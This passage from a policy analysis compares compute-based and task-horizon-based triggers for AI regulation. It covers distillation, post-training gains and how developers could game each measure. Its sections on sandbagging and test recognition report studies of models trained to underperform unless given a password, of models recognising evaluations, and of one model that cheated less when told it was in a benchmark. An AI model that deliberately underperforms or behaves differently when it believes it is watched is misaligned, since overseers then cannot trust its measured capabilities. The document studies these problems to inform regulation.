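The yearly factors describe the whole field, but individual cases show more directly how a developer can improve a model without bringing it much closer to a compute threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of 0.56, which is as much as the leading models gain in a year. Any threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5.

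A likely reason is that OpenAI put more effort into post-training, especially reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length before it answers. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of further pre-training would have changed very little.

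The EU's rules count this compute, but the amount is small compared with its effect. A base model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 9.9 × 10²⁴ after a further 10%, still below the threshold.

This gap may narrow. When the essay appeared, developers' compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If a developer's reasoning training uses 10% as much compute as its pre-training, one tenfold increase would make the two equal. Such growth cannot last long, but once reasoning training takes up a large share of the compute budget, it will noticeably raise the cumulative total. Every operation would still count equally toward that total, although one used for reasoning training seems to improve ability more than one used for pre-training.

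Distillation can save much more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, is a small copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If that ratio applied to a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher's compute does not count toward the student's total, so the student would fall below both the EU and the American thresholds even though the teacher exceeds them.

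DistilBERT is a very small model by current standards, and the ratio may be worse for the broad abilities of a leading model. Distillation also needs a teacher model that already has the ability, so a regulator would normally see an ability first in a model above the threshold and have some warning before smaller copies appeared below it. But the law would not cover the copies, which is a serious gap if the danger depends on how many people have access to the ability.

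Longer reasoning and better scaffolds need no additional training. OpenAI's o3 does considerably better with tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to files, databases and other software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging rules addresses inference compute. It suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, and the paper does not measure a case in which inference compute replaces so much training compute.

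Adding inference compute to the legal total would not solve the problem. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. Even a billion tokens, an enormous amount of reasoning for one task, would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The total for all users could easily exceed the threshold, but it would mostly reflect how popular the model was.

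### When a modified model counts as new

Post-training also raises the question of who is responsible when one company improves another's model. The Commission's one-third test depends only on how much compute the second company adds, and several measured improvements took far less than a third of the original amount:

| Modification | Added compute, relative to the original training | Change in test score |
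|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training, from GPT-4o to o1 | Probably under 10% | 48% to 77% on science questions |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 20% | 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition |
| Fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters | About 2% | 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems |

OpenAI and DeepSeek were modifying their own models, so the additional compute would count toward their totals. An outside company could give an open model the same training without becoming a provider. The third case, which Erben and colleagues describe, is less alarming than it looks from the numbers, because small models trained in this way improve on a narrow kind of problem and are less flexible than larger ones.

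A one-third rule based on compute is easy to apply and spares the many companies that make minor changes. But these cases show that the compute used for a modification is a poor guide to its effect. The Joint Research Centre's collection, which includes the study by Erben and colleagues, also contains a proposal to treat a modified model as new when its behaviour has changed enough. Task horizon could be one measure of that change. Because a full evaluation is slow, a regulator could require it only for modifications that are likely to matter, such as reinforcement learning on a model already close to the threshold.

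### A task horizon can go out of date

Task horizon reflects all of these gains. A distilled model that completes four-hour tasks has a four-hour horizon, even if its training used little compute. The formula of Ho and colleagues gives GPT-4.5 a horizon of about 23 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, so a one-hour trigger would have covered GPT-5, the more capable model, but not GPT-4.5.

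A task-horizon result describes a model with a particular scaffold and inference budget. A scaffold written a year after the test could lengthen the horizon considerably. Developers also continue to train models after release, and anyone can fine-tune an open model. The compute total changes only with further training, and the developer can add those operations to it, but detecting a longer task horizon requires repeating the test.

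By a rough calculation, a model's measured task horizon could be outdated within months. Anthropic once estimated informally that post-training improvements are equivalent to a threefold increase in compute each year. With Ho and colleagues' average k, that adds 0.168 × ln 3 ≈ 0.18 to the capability score, which roughly doubles the task horizon. If these improvements applied to a model already on the market with a tested horizon of six hours, it would pass an eight-hour trigger about five months later. Both inputs are weak, and many improvements will not transfer to an existing model, but a law would still be unwise to rely on a single test at release. Anthropic's former policy, which called for a new assessment after six months' worth of such improvements, would be a reasonable starting point.

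### How soon the leaders pass a fixed horizon

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that the doubling time may have shortened to about four months in 2024. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in their benchmark data, where the yearly gain in capability nearly doubled after April 2024. They give a doubling time of about five months for task horizon, although their formula implies closer to four months.

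METR's later results suggest that the faster pace continued. The task horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 the following February, which implies that it doubled about every three and a half months. But two models with such wide confidence intervals cannot establish a trend.

| Doubling time | Leading horizon one year after it reaches 1 hour | Time from 1 hour to 8 hours |
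|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 21 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 hours | 15 months |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 12 months |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 hours | 10½ months |

Legislation often takes longer than this. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. If the leading model's task horizon doubles every four months, it grows more than fivefold in that time. If the legislature had set a task-horizon trigger that only the best model of March 2026 could reach, many models could be above it when the law took effect.

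After the leading models pass a horizon threshold, models trained with less compute pass it too. If the first model with a one-hour horizon takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the compute required falls sixfold a year, a developer can build an equivalent with 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. The number of models above a fixed horizon may therefore grow even faster than the number above a fixed amount of compute, because more training compute and better methods both lengthen horizons. This is acceptable if the law is meant to cover every model with a certain ability, but a regulator with a fixed staff will be unable to examine all of them closely for long.

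### Whether to lower the compute threshold or raise it

A legislature has to lower a compute threshold as methods improve if it wants to keep covering models of the same ability, but raise it as training runs grow if it wants to cover only the leading models. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that is multiplied by 4.5 each year to keep up with the leading models reaches 9 × 10²⁷ after three years. One that is divided by six each year to track a fixed ability falls to 4.6 × 10²³, about 20,000 times lower.

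In their advice to the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current level covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The aim would be to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close examination. They suggest that the authority review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and what is known about efficiency.

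Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, mainly because a regulator can evaluate only so many models properly and a lower threshold would bring in many old and minor ones. In Kumar and Manning's data, 4 notable models were above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023, 19 were above 10²⁴ and 54 were above 10²³. A law with a falling threshold might therefore need an exemption for models released before a certain date. Erben and colleagues also point out that an ability can become less dangerous as society adapts, for instance when defenders use the same kind of model to find and repair flaws in software.

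The AI Act gives some support to this approach because it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model that has fallen far behind them arguably no longer qualifies.

The argument for raising the threshold is weaker where it relies on efficiency. Erben and colleagues assume that training compute is growing faster than efficiency, though they acknowledge that the evidence is uncertain. The assumption holds if efficiency improves threefold a year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, but not if efficiency improves sixfold or more. They say the threshold might need to be lowered in that case. They also warn that compute thresholds would fail if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through post-training with little additional compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 suggests that developers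 can do this to some extent.

A higher threshold would also leave out capable models from efficient developers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a borderline case at 10²⁵ FLOP, would be far below a threshold of 10²⁶ and outside the class, however well it performed, unless the Commission designated it. If such a model proved catastrophically dangerous, *The Closing Window* would require lowering the threshold to cover it.

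Limited staff is a better argument for lighter duties than for a higher threshold. Kumar and Manning note that governments can reduce the burden on less risky models and expand their own capacity, or narrow the scope of the law. Most regulators could handle short notifications from 77 developers, but not 77 full evaluations. A regulator could keep a low threshold for notification, so that it at least knows about the efficient models, and use the notifications to decide which models to examine.

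Raising the threshold once would not keep the number of new models above it steady either. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 17 new models above 10²⁶ in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. Keeping the number near 10 to 20 a year would require raising the threshold repeatedly. Erben and colleagues consider tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that amount, so that it adjusts automatically. But a competitor's announcement could then change a developer's obligations, and the developer would have trouble planning because the threshold might move while its model was still in training.

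The study is not entirely consistent about the procedure. Its summary proposes the two reviews a year, but its main text prefers continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because breakthroughs can come between scheduled reviews. The two approaches can be combined if the body publishes the range within which it expects the threshold to move and changes the threshold between reviews only in emergencies.

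A legislature that wants a task-horizon threshold to cover a fixed ability can keep the same number of hours, apart from corrections when the task suite changes. It has to raise the number only if it wants to cover just the leading models or if society has learned to cope with the ability. Keeping pace with the leading models would require larger increases than with a compute threshold. Between two reviews six months apart, the largest training runs roughly double, while the leading task horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every four months. A threshold of 16 hours would then have to rise to 45 at the next review and to 128 at the one after that, and evaluators would need enough tasks of those lengths ready each time.

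## How each measure can be gamed, and how a regulator would notice

A developer near a compute threshold can avoid the extra duties by using less compute, or by reporting less than it used. Near a task-horizon threshold, it needs to score low on the official test. That conflicts with its commercial interests, because customers and investors pay for models that can do long tasks, and few of them care how much compute a model was trained with.

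### What a developer gives up

A developer can lawfully stay under the threshold by using less compute, and it gives up little capability if the planned run is only slightly above the threshold. The formulas of Ho and colleagues imply that cutting a run from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP shortens the model's task horizon by only about 6%. Cutting a run from 3 × 10²⁵ to just under 10²⁵ FLOP would roughly halve the horizon. A developer planning a run far above the threshold therefore has more to gain from a false report than from a smaller run.

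A developer that really made its model worse at long tasks would lose sales. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, relies partly on this deterrent. It proposes a trigger based on a weighted score across well-known benchmarks. Companies use the same benchmarks to advertise their models, so a low score would make a model look poor to customers.

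The deterrent is weaker for task horizon if the regulator uses private tasks and keeps the result confidential, because the developer could score low on the official test and show its customers other results. The regulator can still compare the two. If a model has an official horizon of three hours and its developer advertises agents that finish two-day engineering projects unattended, the regulator has good reason to test again. The advertisement proves little by itself, since a company can pick its best example and its best scaffold.

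Developers may also publish less about a measure once it can trigger regulation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that laboratories may be reluctant to share measures of how far AI automates their own research, partly because they fear a regulatory response.

A regulator can't use public claims to check a model that a company keeps for its own use, because the company doesn't advertise it and no customer can report that it does better than its official score. The same problem arises with a model built for a single client under a confidentiality agreement. Training either kind of model still takes chips and electricity, so a compute threshold has an advantage here, provided the law covers models that never reach the market. The AI Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the market.

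### Staying below a compute threshold

Erben and colleagues distinguish between providers that under-report the compute of a declared model and providers that fail to declare a large run at all. Both break the law. A provider can also choose a design that falls outside the count, which may be legal. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation does not count toward the student model's total. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute gives providers an incentive to choose designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

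A provider close to the threshold may be able to stay under it without an unusual design, because the guidelines let it choose its estimation method. If its parameter estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its hardware estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵, it has a reason to prefer the first, since only that one is below the threshold.

Providers might also try to influence the threshold. Erben and colleagues expect that if review dates were fixed, some providers would time their development around them or disclose information selectively. If the law tied the threshold to the largest known training run, a company could raise the threshold for everyone by announcing a very large run, even if it never released the model.

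### Checking declared compute

A regulator's easiest check is to require two estimates of training compute, one based on hardware and one on parameters, and compare them. Erben and colleagues regard a difference of more than a factor of ten as implausible and evidence of non-compliance. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so the regulator should ask about the inputs when the difference is between twofold and tenfold.

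Comparing the parameter and hardware estimates catches a careless false report more easily than a consistent one. Suppose a provider used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP but reports only a fifth of its training tokens. The parameter estimate falls to 8 × 10²⁴, but the hardware estimate is still well above the EU threshold. If the provider also reports only a fifth of its chip-hours, the two estimates agree again. Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison cannot expose this kind of fraud, because both estimates rely on the provider's own information. They suggest a further estimate from energy consumption, which the Act requires providers to document. A false report would then have to match the electricity figures too.

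Cloud companies can supply evidence that does not come from the developer. They already keep billing records of how many chips a customer rents, of what type, how the chips are connected and for how long. A regulator can use these records to calculate an upper limit on the training compute, but not the exact amount, because the customer may have used some chips for other work. Ansari considers such records usable now and cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

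Cloud companies' records have gaps because a developer can split its training among several providers or use its own data centre, and some developers belong to the same corporation as their provider. According to Erben and colleagues, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need either help from other governments or a way to enforce EU law abroad. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to prove that it has complied. This would help honest developers in borderline cases but would not expose dishonest ones, because they would not ask for the records.

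To find undeclared runs, a regulator first has to know who could carry them out. Cloud companies could verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The regulator could also keep a register of large clusters, based on company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. If all of them trained one model at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 hours and 10²⁶ in just over eight days. The register would show that Meta could train such a model, but a run that short would be easy to miss among the cluster's other work.

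A regulator can also check declared compute against a model's performance. Scaling laws predict roughly how well a model should do for a given amount of compute, so Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that do unusually well for the amount declared. This needs no confidential data and can reveal undeclared runs too. However, an efficient developer looks much like a dishonest one, so unusual performance is a good reason to ask for the records but a weak basis for a penalty. An honest declaration for GPT-5, for example, would probably have looked suspicious next to one for GPT-4.5.

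Employees may be the best source for detecting a consistent lie about training compute, because many people involved in a large training run know its size. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Employees can also use a confidential whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Regulators can't count on an employee coming forward, though a developer that files a false report runs the risk that one will.

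Chips that securely count their own operations would provide much stronger evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years for it to spread widely. Regulators could therefore hardly rely on these chips before the early 2030s.

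### Lowering a task horizon

If the developer runs the test, the simplest way for it to get a low score is weak elicitation, such as using a poor scaffold, allowing too little reasoning or stopping work on the set-up early. Hobbhahn and colleagues think this is unlikely in question-and-answer tests, where the regulator can prescribe nearly every detail, but easier in tests of agents that use tools over many steps. Task horizon is measured with these agent tests.

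Sandbagging is harder to prevent because it can work even when the test is well run. A developer might train the model to do badly on certain tasks, or submit a different version from the one it sells. Training the model on the test tasks instead raises its score, which may bring it under regulation even if it is less capable than the score suggests. A developer might do this to impress investors, though it wouldn't help them avoid regulation.

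The design of the trigger can make sandbagging easier. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would stop testing a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The percentage is illustrative, but under any such rule a developer could avoid all the remaining tests by lowering one score. With METR's suite, a developer would need to lower only a few results on the longest tasks.

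*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators can spot a model that sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests unless the input contained a password. With the password, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it still had the ability. The other three models performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the two sandbaggers without knowing how the first had trained the models.

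The evaluators had 160 hours of staff time to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly: they missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three normal models as sandbaggers. Reading the answers helped little because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model.

The evaluators then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training sometimes improved the normal models too, so the evaluators still classified only two of the five models correctly. These errors matter less for a legal trigger than for an accusation of fraud, because a regulator checking whether a model is above a threshold needs to know its full performance but doesn't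 need to know why the first score was low.

The result may not carry over to task horizon. Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear correct answers, and they caution that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that strategically underperforms without being trained to. A correct example of an eight-hour task also costs far more to produce than the answer to an exam question. The regulator would also need permission to train the developer's model, not just use it.

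### Models that recognise a test

The models in that experiment underperformed because researchers had trained them to. A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge, but it would have to recognise that it was being tested and then deliberately do worse. There is much better evidence that models recognise tests than that they deliberately underperform on them.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model from each closed developer did better than its predecessors. These scores measure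 how well models can recognize tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted, and Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Some models do say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models and saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of some test runs, and a later post on Apollo's blog, which found that related reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a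 few months.

A model that recognises it is being tested does not always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them in the other. A model can therefore get an unrepresentative score by misunderstanding the test, without intending to hide anything.

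A newer model may behave differently when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line in the instructions said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, one sentence in the instructions could change a measured task horizon, because METR normally counts cheating as failure.

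Neither experiment shows a model deliberately hiding its ability to do long tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently, so a high recognition score does not prove sandbagging. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the test. An evaluator working under a task-horizon law might face the same choice, so the law would need a rule for models without a valid score.

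### Making a low score harder to produce

Hobbhahn and colleagues would have the regulator prescribe the test procedure, including the prompts, the number of runs and the tools. Agents would get a command line, the programming language Python and a file editor. This leaves a developer less room to choose a poor set-up. But a model built for different tools may score below its real ability, so Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the specifications every six months.

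A regulator would forbid developers to train on the test items, whether to raise the score or to lower it. Statistical analysis or a whistleblower might reveal a breach. But statistics alone can mislead, because a model may do unusually well on published tasks for legitimate reasons, as METR concluded Opus 4.6 did.

Hidden tasks make it harder to prepare a model to score artificially high or low. If a model does much better on public tasks than on similar hidden ones, its developer may have trained it on the public ones; if it does much worse, the developer may have taught it to fail them. A model that recognises when it is being tested could hold back on both sets, and the comparison would not reveal this. Sarma and colleagues recommend strict access controls for hidden tasks and a steady supply of new ones, since leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years.

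Hobbhahn and colleagues would let providers test their own models, at least at first. If the authority then got a substantially better result using the methods the provider said it had used, the authority's score would prevail. This rule is useful, but unless the law adds a penalty, a provider caught this way would be no worse off than an honest one. Independent testers could instead run the test from the outset, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to fund such work outside the laboratories. This would remove the provider's control over elicitation, but to detect a model trained to underperform, the testers would also need time and the right to train it.

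A regulator could also test the version that customers use, through the ordinary commercial service and without announcing the test. A developer would find it hard to weaken that version for the regulator alone. But each test would make any private tasks it used less secret, because the developer could see them in its records.

### A false record and a low score

If a provider used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but reports 9 × 10²⁴, a regulator can discover the false report through chip records, invoices, electricity bills or former employees, possibly years later. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information can lead to fines, according to Mondaq.

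A developer can report a low task-horizon score without saying anything false, because the model did fail those tasks with that scaffold on that day. To challenge the score, a regulator has to show what the model could have done under other conditions, and to punish the developer, it may also have to show intent. A higher score in a second test may not settle the matter, because METR's confidence intervals are so wide that the developer could attribute even a large difference to chance.

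The law could require developers to keep the results of all their internal tests, declare the longest horizon they have measured, and describe the scaffold in their own products. A developer that had measured 20 hours and reported six would then be making a false declaration, which an audit could detect. The audit would find no discrepancy if the developer had deliberately avoided measuring the horizon, or if the model had also held back in the developer's own tests.

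Compute has a similar weakness, because a developer can choose a design that uses compute the rules don't count. The developer's declaration is then accurate, and an audit would confirm it. The regulator can respond by changing the counting rule or, in the EU, by designating the model individually, which requires evidence of what the model can do.

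## Which measure tracks dangerous capability better

To compare the two measures fairly, researchers would need models with known training compute, a measured task horizon and independent results on dangerous tasks, such as a simulated attack on a network. They could then check whether ranking the models by compute or by horizon better matches their ranking on the dangerous tasks.

The models compared should all come from the same few months, because compute, horizon and nearly every test score have risen from year to year. Over a longer period, either measure would seem to predict danger well, and so would the release date. Researchers should also check whether each measure improves predictions when the other is already known. If several models used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and those with longer horizons were better at attacking networks, horizon would help predict danger in a way that compute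 alone could not.

A legislature also needs to know what share of dangerous models fall below the threshold, and estimating this takes a large sample. Even if a threshold caught all ten dangerous models in a sample, it could still miss up to 26% of all dangerous models, at 95% confidence.

No published study appears to make this comparison, so the evidence has to come from separate sources that seldom cover the same models.

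### What the public figures show

Most of the horizons in the table below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is from METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), which used an earlier set of 76 tasks. The attack results are from a 32-step simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The compute figures are rougher. Heim and Koessler place GPT-4 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the parameter method gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. If post-training took 20% of the total, R1 used about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 3 had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so Grok 4 probably did too. GPT-5 used roughly a fifth as much compute as Grok 4. Blank cells mark unknown values.

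| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% horizon | Simulated network attack | Caught by 10²⁵ FLOP or 1 hour? | Caught by 10²⁶ FLOP or 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 3.5 minutes | | **Compute only** | Neither |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 35 minutes | | Neither | Neither |
| GPT-4.5 | Probably more than GPT-5 | | | | |
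| o3 | | 121 minutes | | | |
| Grok 4 | Probably above 10²⁶ | 109 minutes (older suite) | | Both | **Compute only** |
| GPT-5 | About a fifth of Grok 4's | 214 minutes | | Probably both | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | About 12 hours | 16 steps on average | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ for pre-training | | Fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | | | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | | |
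| Claude Mythos Preview | | At least 16 hours | 22 steps on average; completed in 3 of 10 attempts | | |

In both clear disagreements, the model exceeds the compute threshold but not the horizon threshold. GPT-4.5 is probably another case at the lower pair of thresholds, since Ho and colleagues' formula gives it a horizon of only 23 minutes.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be the opposite case. Its pre-training compute is 3% below 10²⁵ FLOP, and METR's tracker lists no horizon for it. On short cyber tasks it does about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is more than five hours. On the network attack it does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon is about two hours, so its horizon is probably longer than one hour.

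Four models have figures for both compute and horizon, which gives six pairs to compare. The two measures rank three pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders. The remaining pair, GPT-4 and GPT-5, cannot be ranked by compute with any confidence. In one of the two reversals, Grok 4 used more compute than GPT-5 but had a shorter horizon on the older suite (109 minutes against 138), a difference well within the measurement error. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 used less than half the compute of GPT-4 and had about ten times its horizon, although it came out nearly two years later.

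No model in the table has all three figures. The table shows that the two triggers would select different models, but not which trigger better identifies models with dangerous capabilities.

### Cyberattacks

Cybersecurity offers the most evidence, because the AI Security Institute has given the same tasks to models from several developers. In its simulated attack, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a company network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. The network has four subnets and about 20 machines, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

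The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts each for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times and was the first model to do so. Opus 4.6, the next best model, never completed it. METR's time horizons rank the two models in the same order, but this compares only two models, and the one released later did better on both measures.

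A more demanding check is whether a horizon predicts how often a model completes the 20-hour attack. METR's formula gives a prediction if the slope is 0.6, the average on METR's original tasks. For Mythos Preview, a horizon of 16 hours implies success in 45% of attempts, and the model succeeded in 30%. For Opus 4.6, the prediction depends on which estimate of its horizon goes into the formula:

| 50% horizon used for Opus 4.6 | Predicted success on a 20-hour task | Chance of no success in ten attempts |
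|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (METR's main estimate) | 39% | Under 1% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes (METR's lowest recalculation) | 24% | 6% |
| 3 hours (offensive cyber tasks only) | 16% | 17% |

The three-hour figure comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both had a horizon of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. METR's general horizon for Opus 4.6 is four times longer and is a much worse predictor of the model's failure on the network attack.

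One attack is not enough to show which measure tracks dangerous capability better. Success varies so much between tasks of the same length that ten attempts at one task provide much less evidence than one attempt at each of ten tasks. The token budgets also differed greatly. Still, the calculation suggests that a regulator worried about network attacks should prefer a horizon measured on cyber tasks.

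The AI Security Institute also measures its own cyber horizons, using short, self-contained problems such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does. It measures them at an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. With these settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the leading horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. The Institute calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons. Software and cyber horizons have thus grown at a similar pace, although some of this agreement is expected because METR's suite also contains cyber tasks.

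Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the AI Security Institute's trend. The Institute's longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that the Institute could not calculate a horizon. Like METR's horizon, a cyber horizon therefore has too few long tasks to measure models as they become more dangerous.

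The same tests show how much the danger can grow with little change in training compute. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that one before. The improvement on The Last Ones could be chance, but the result on Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss. Developers do not publish how much compute such an update uses, and that compute would matter for a compute-based trigger only if it took the model's total across the threshold.

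Comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-4 gives the clearest evidence on how well training compute tracks dangerous capability. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Opus 4.5, a leading closed model released five months earlier. In the spring of 2024, when GPT-4 and its close relatives were among the best models available, the leading models could barely complete cyber tasks for beginners. Yet GPT-4's training used more compute than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore catches GPT-4 but may miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more capable at cyber tasks.

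Among models released at about the same time, compute may track dangerous capability better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and was far less capable than either. If the two closed models used much more compute, as seems likely, ranking by compute would have correctly placed them above DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The results also suggest that models with similar skill at short cyber tasks can differ in their ability to sustain a long attack. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but got less far than Sonnet 4.5 in the long attack. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 in the long attack. Task horizon should reflect this difference, which a count of operations cannot capture. The AI Security Institute treats the comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on few simulated attacks,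 and because a model may stall for lack of either a cyber skill or the ability to keep a plan going.

None of these networks had defenders trying to detect the intruder, so a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need active defenders, which makes the tests more expensive and their results dependent on the defenders' skill. Until evaluators run such tests widely, they will have only an incomplete benchmark for judging compute and horizon.

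### Biology

The danger in biology is usually that a model helps a person, so the model's own ability to finish a long task matters less. That help could be considerable. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that AI systems outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done.

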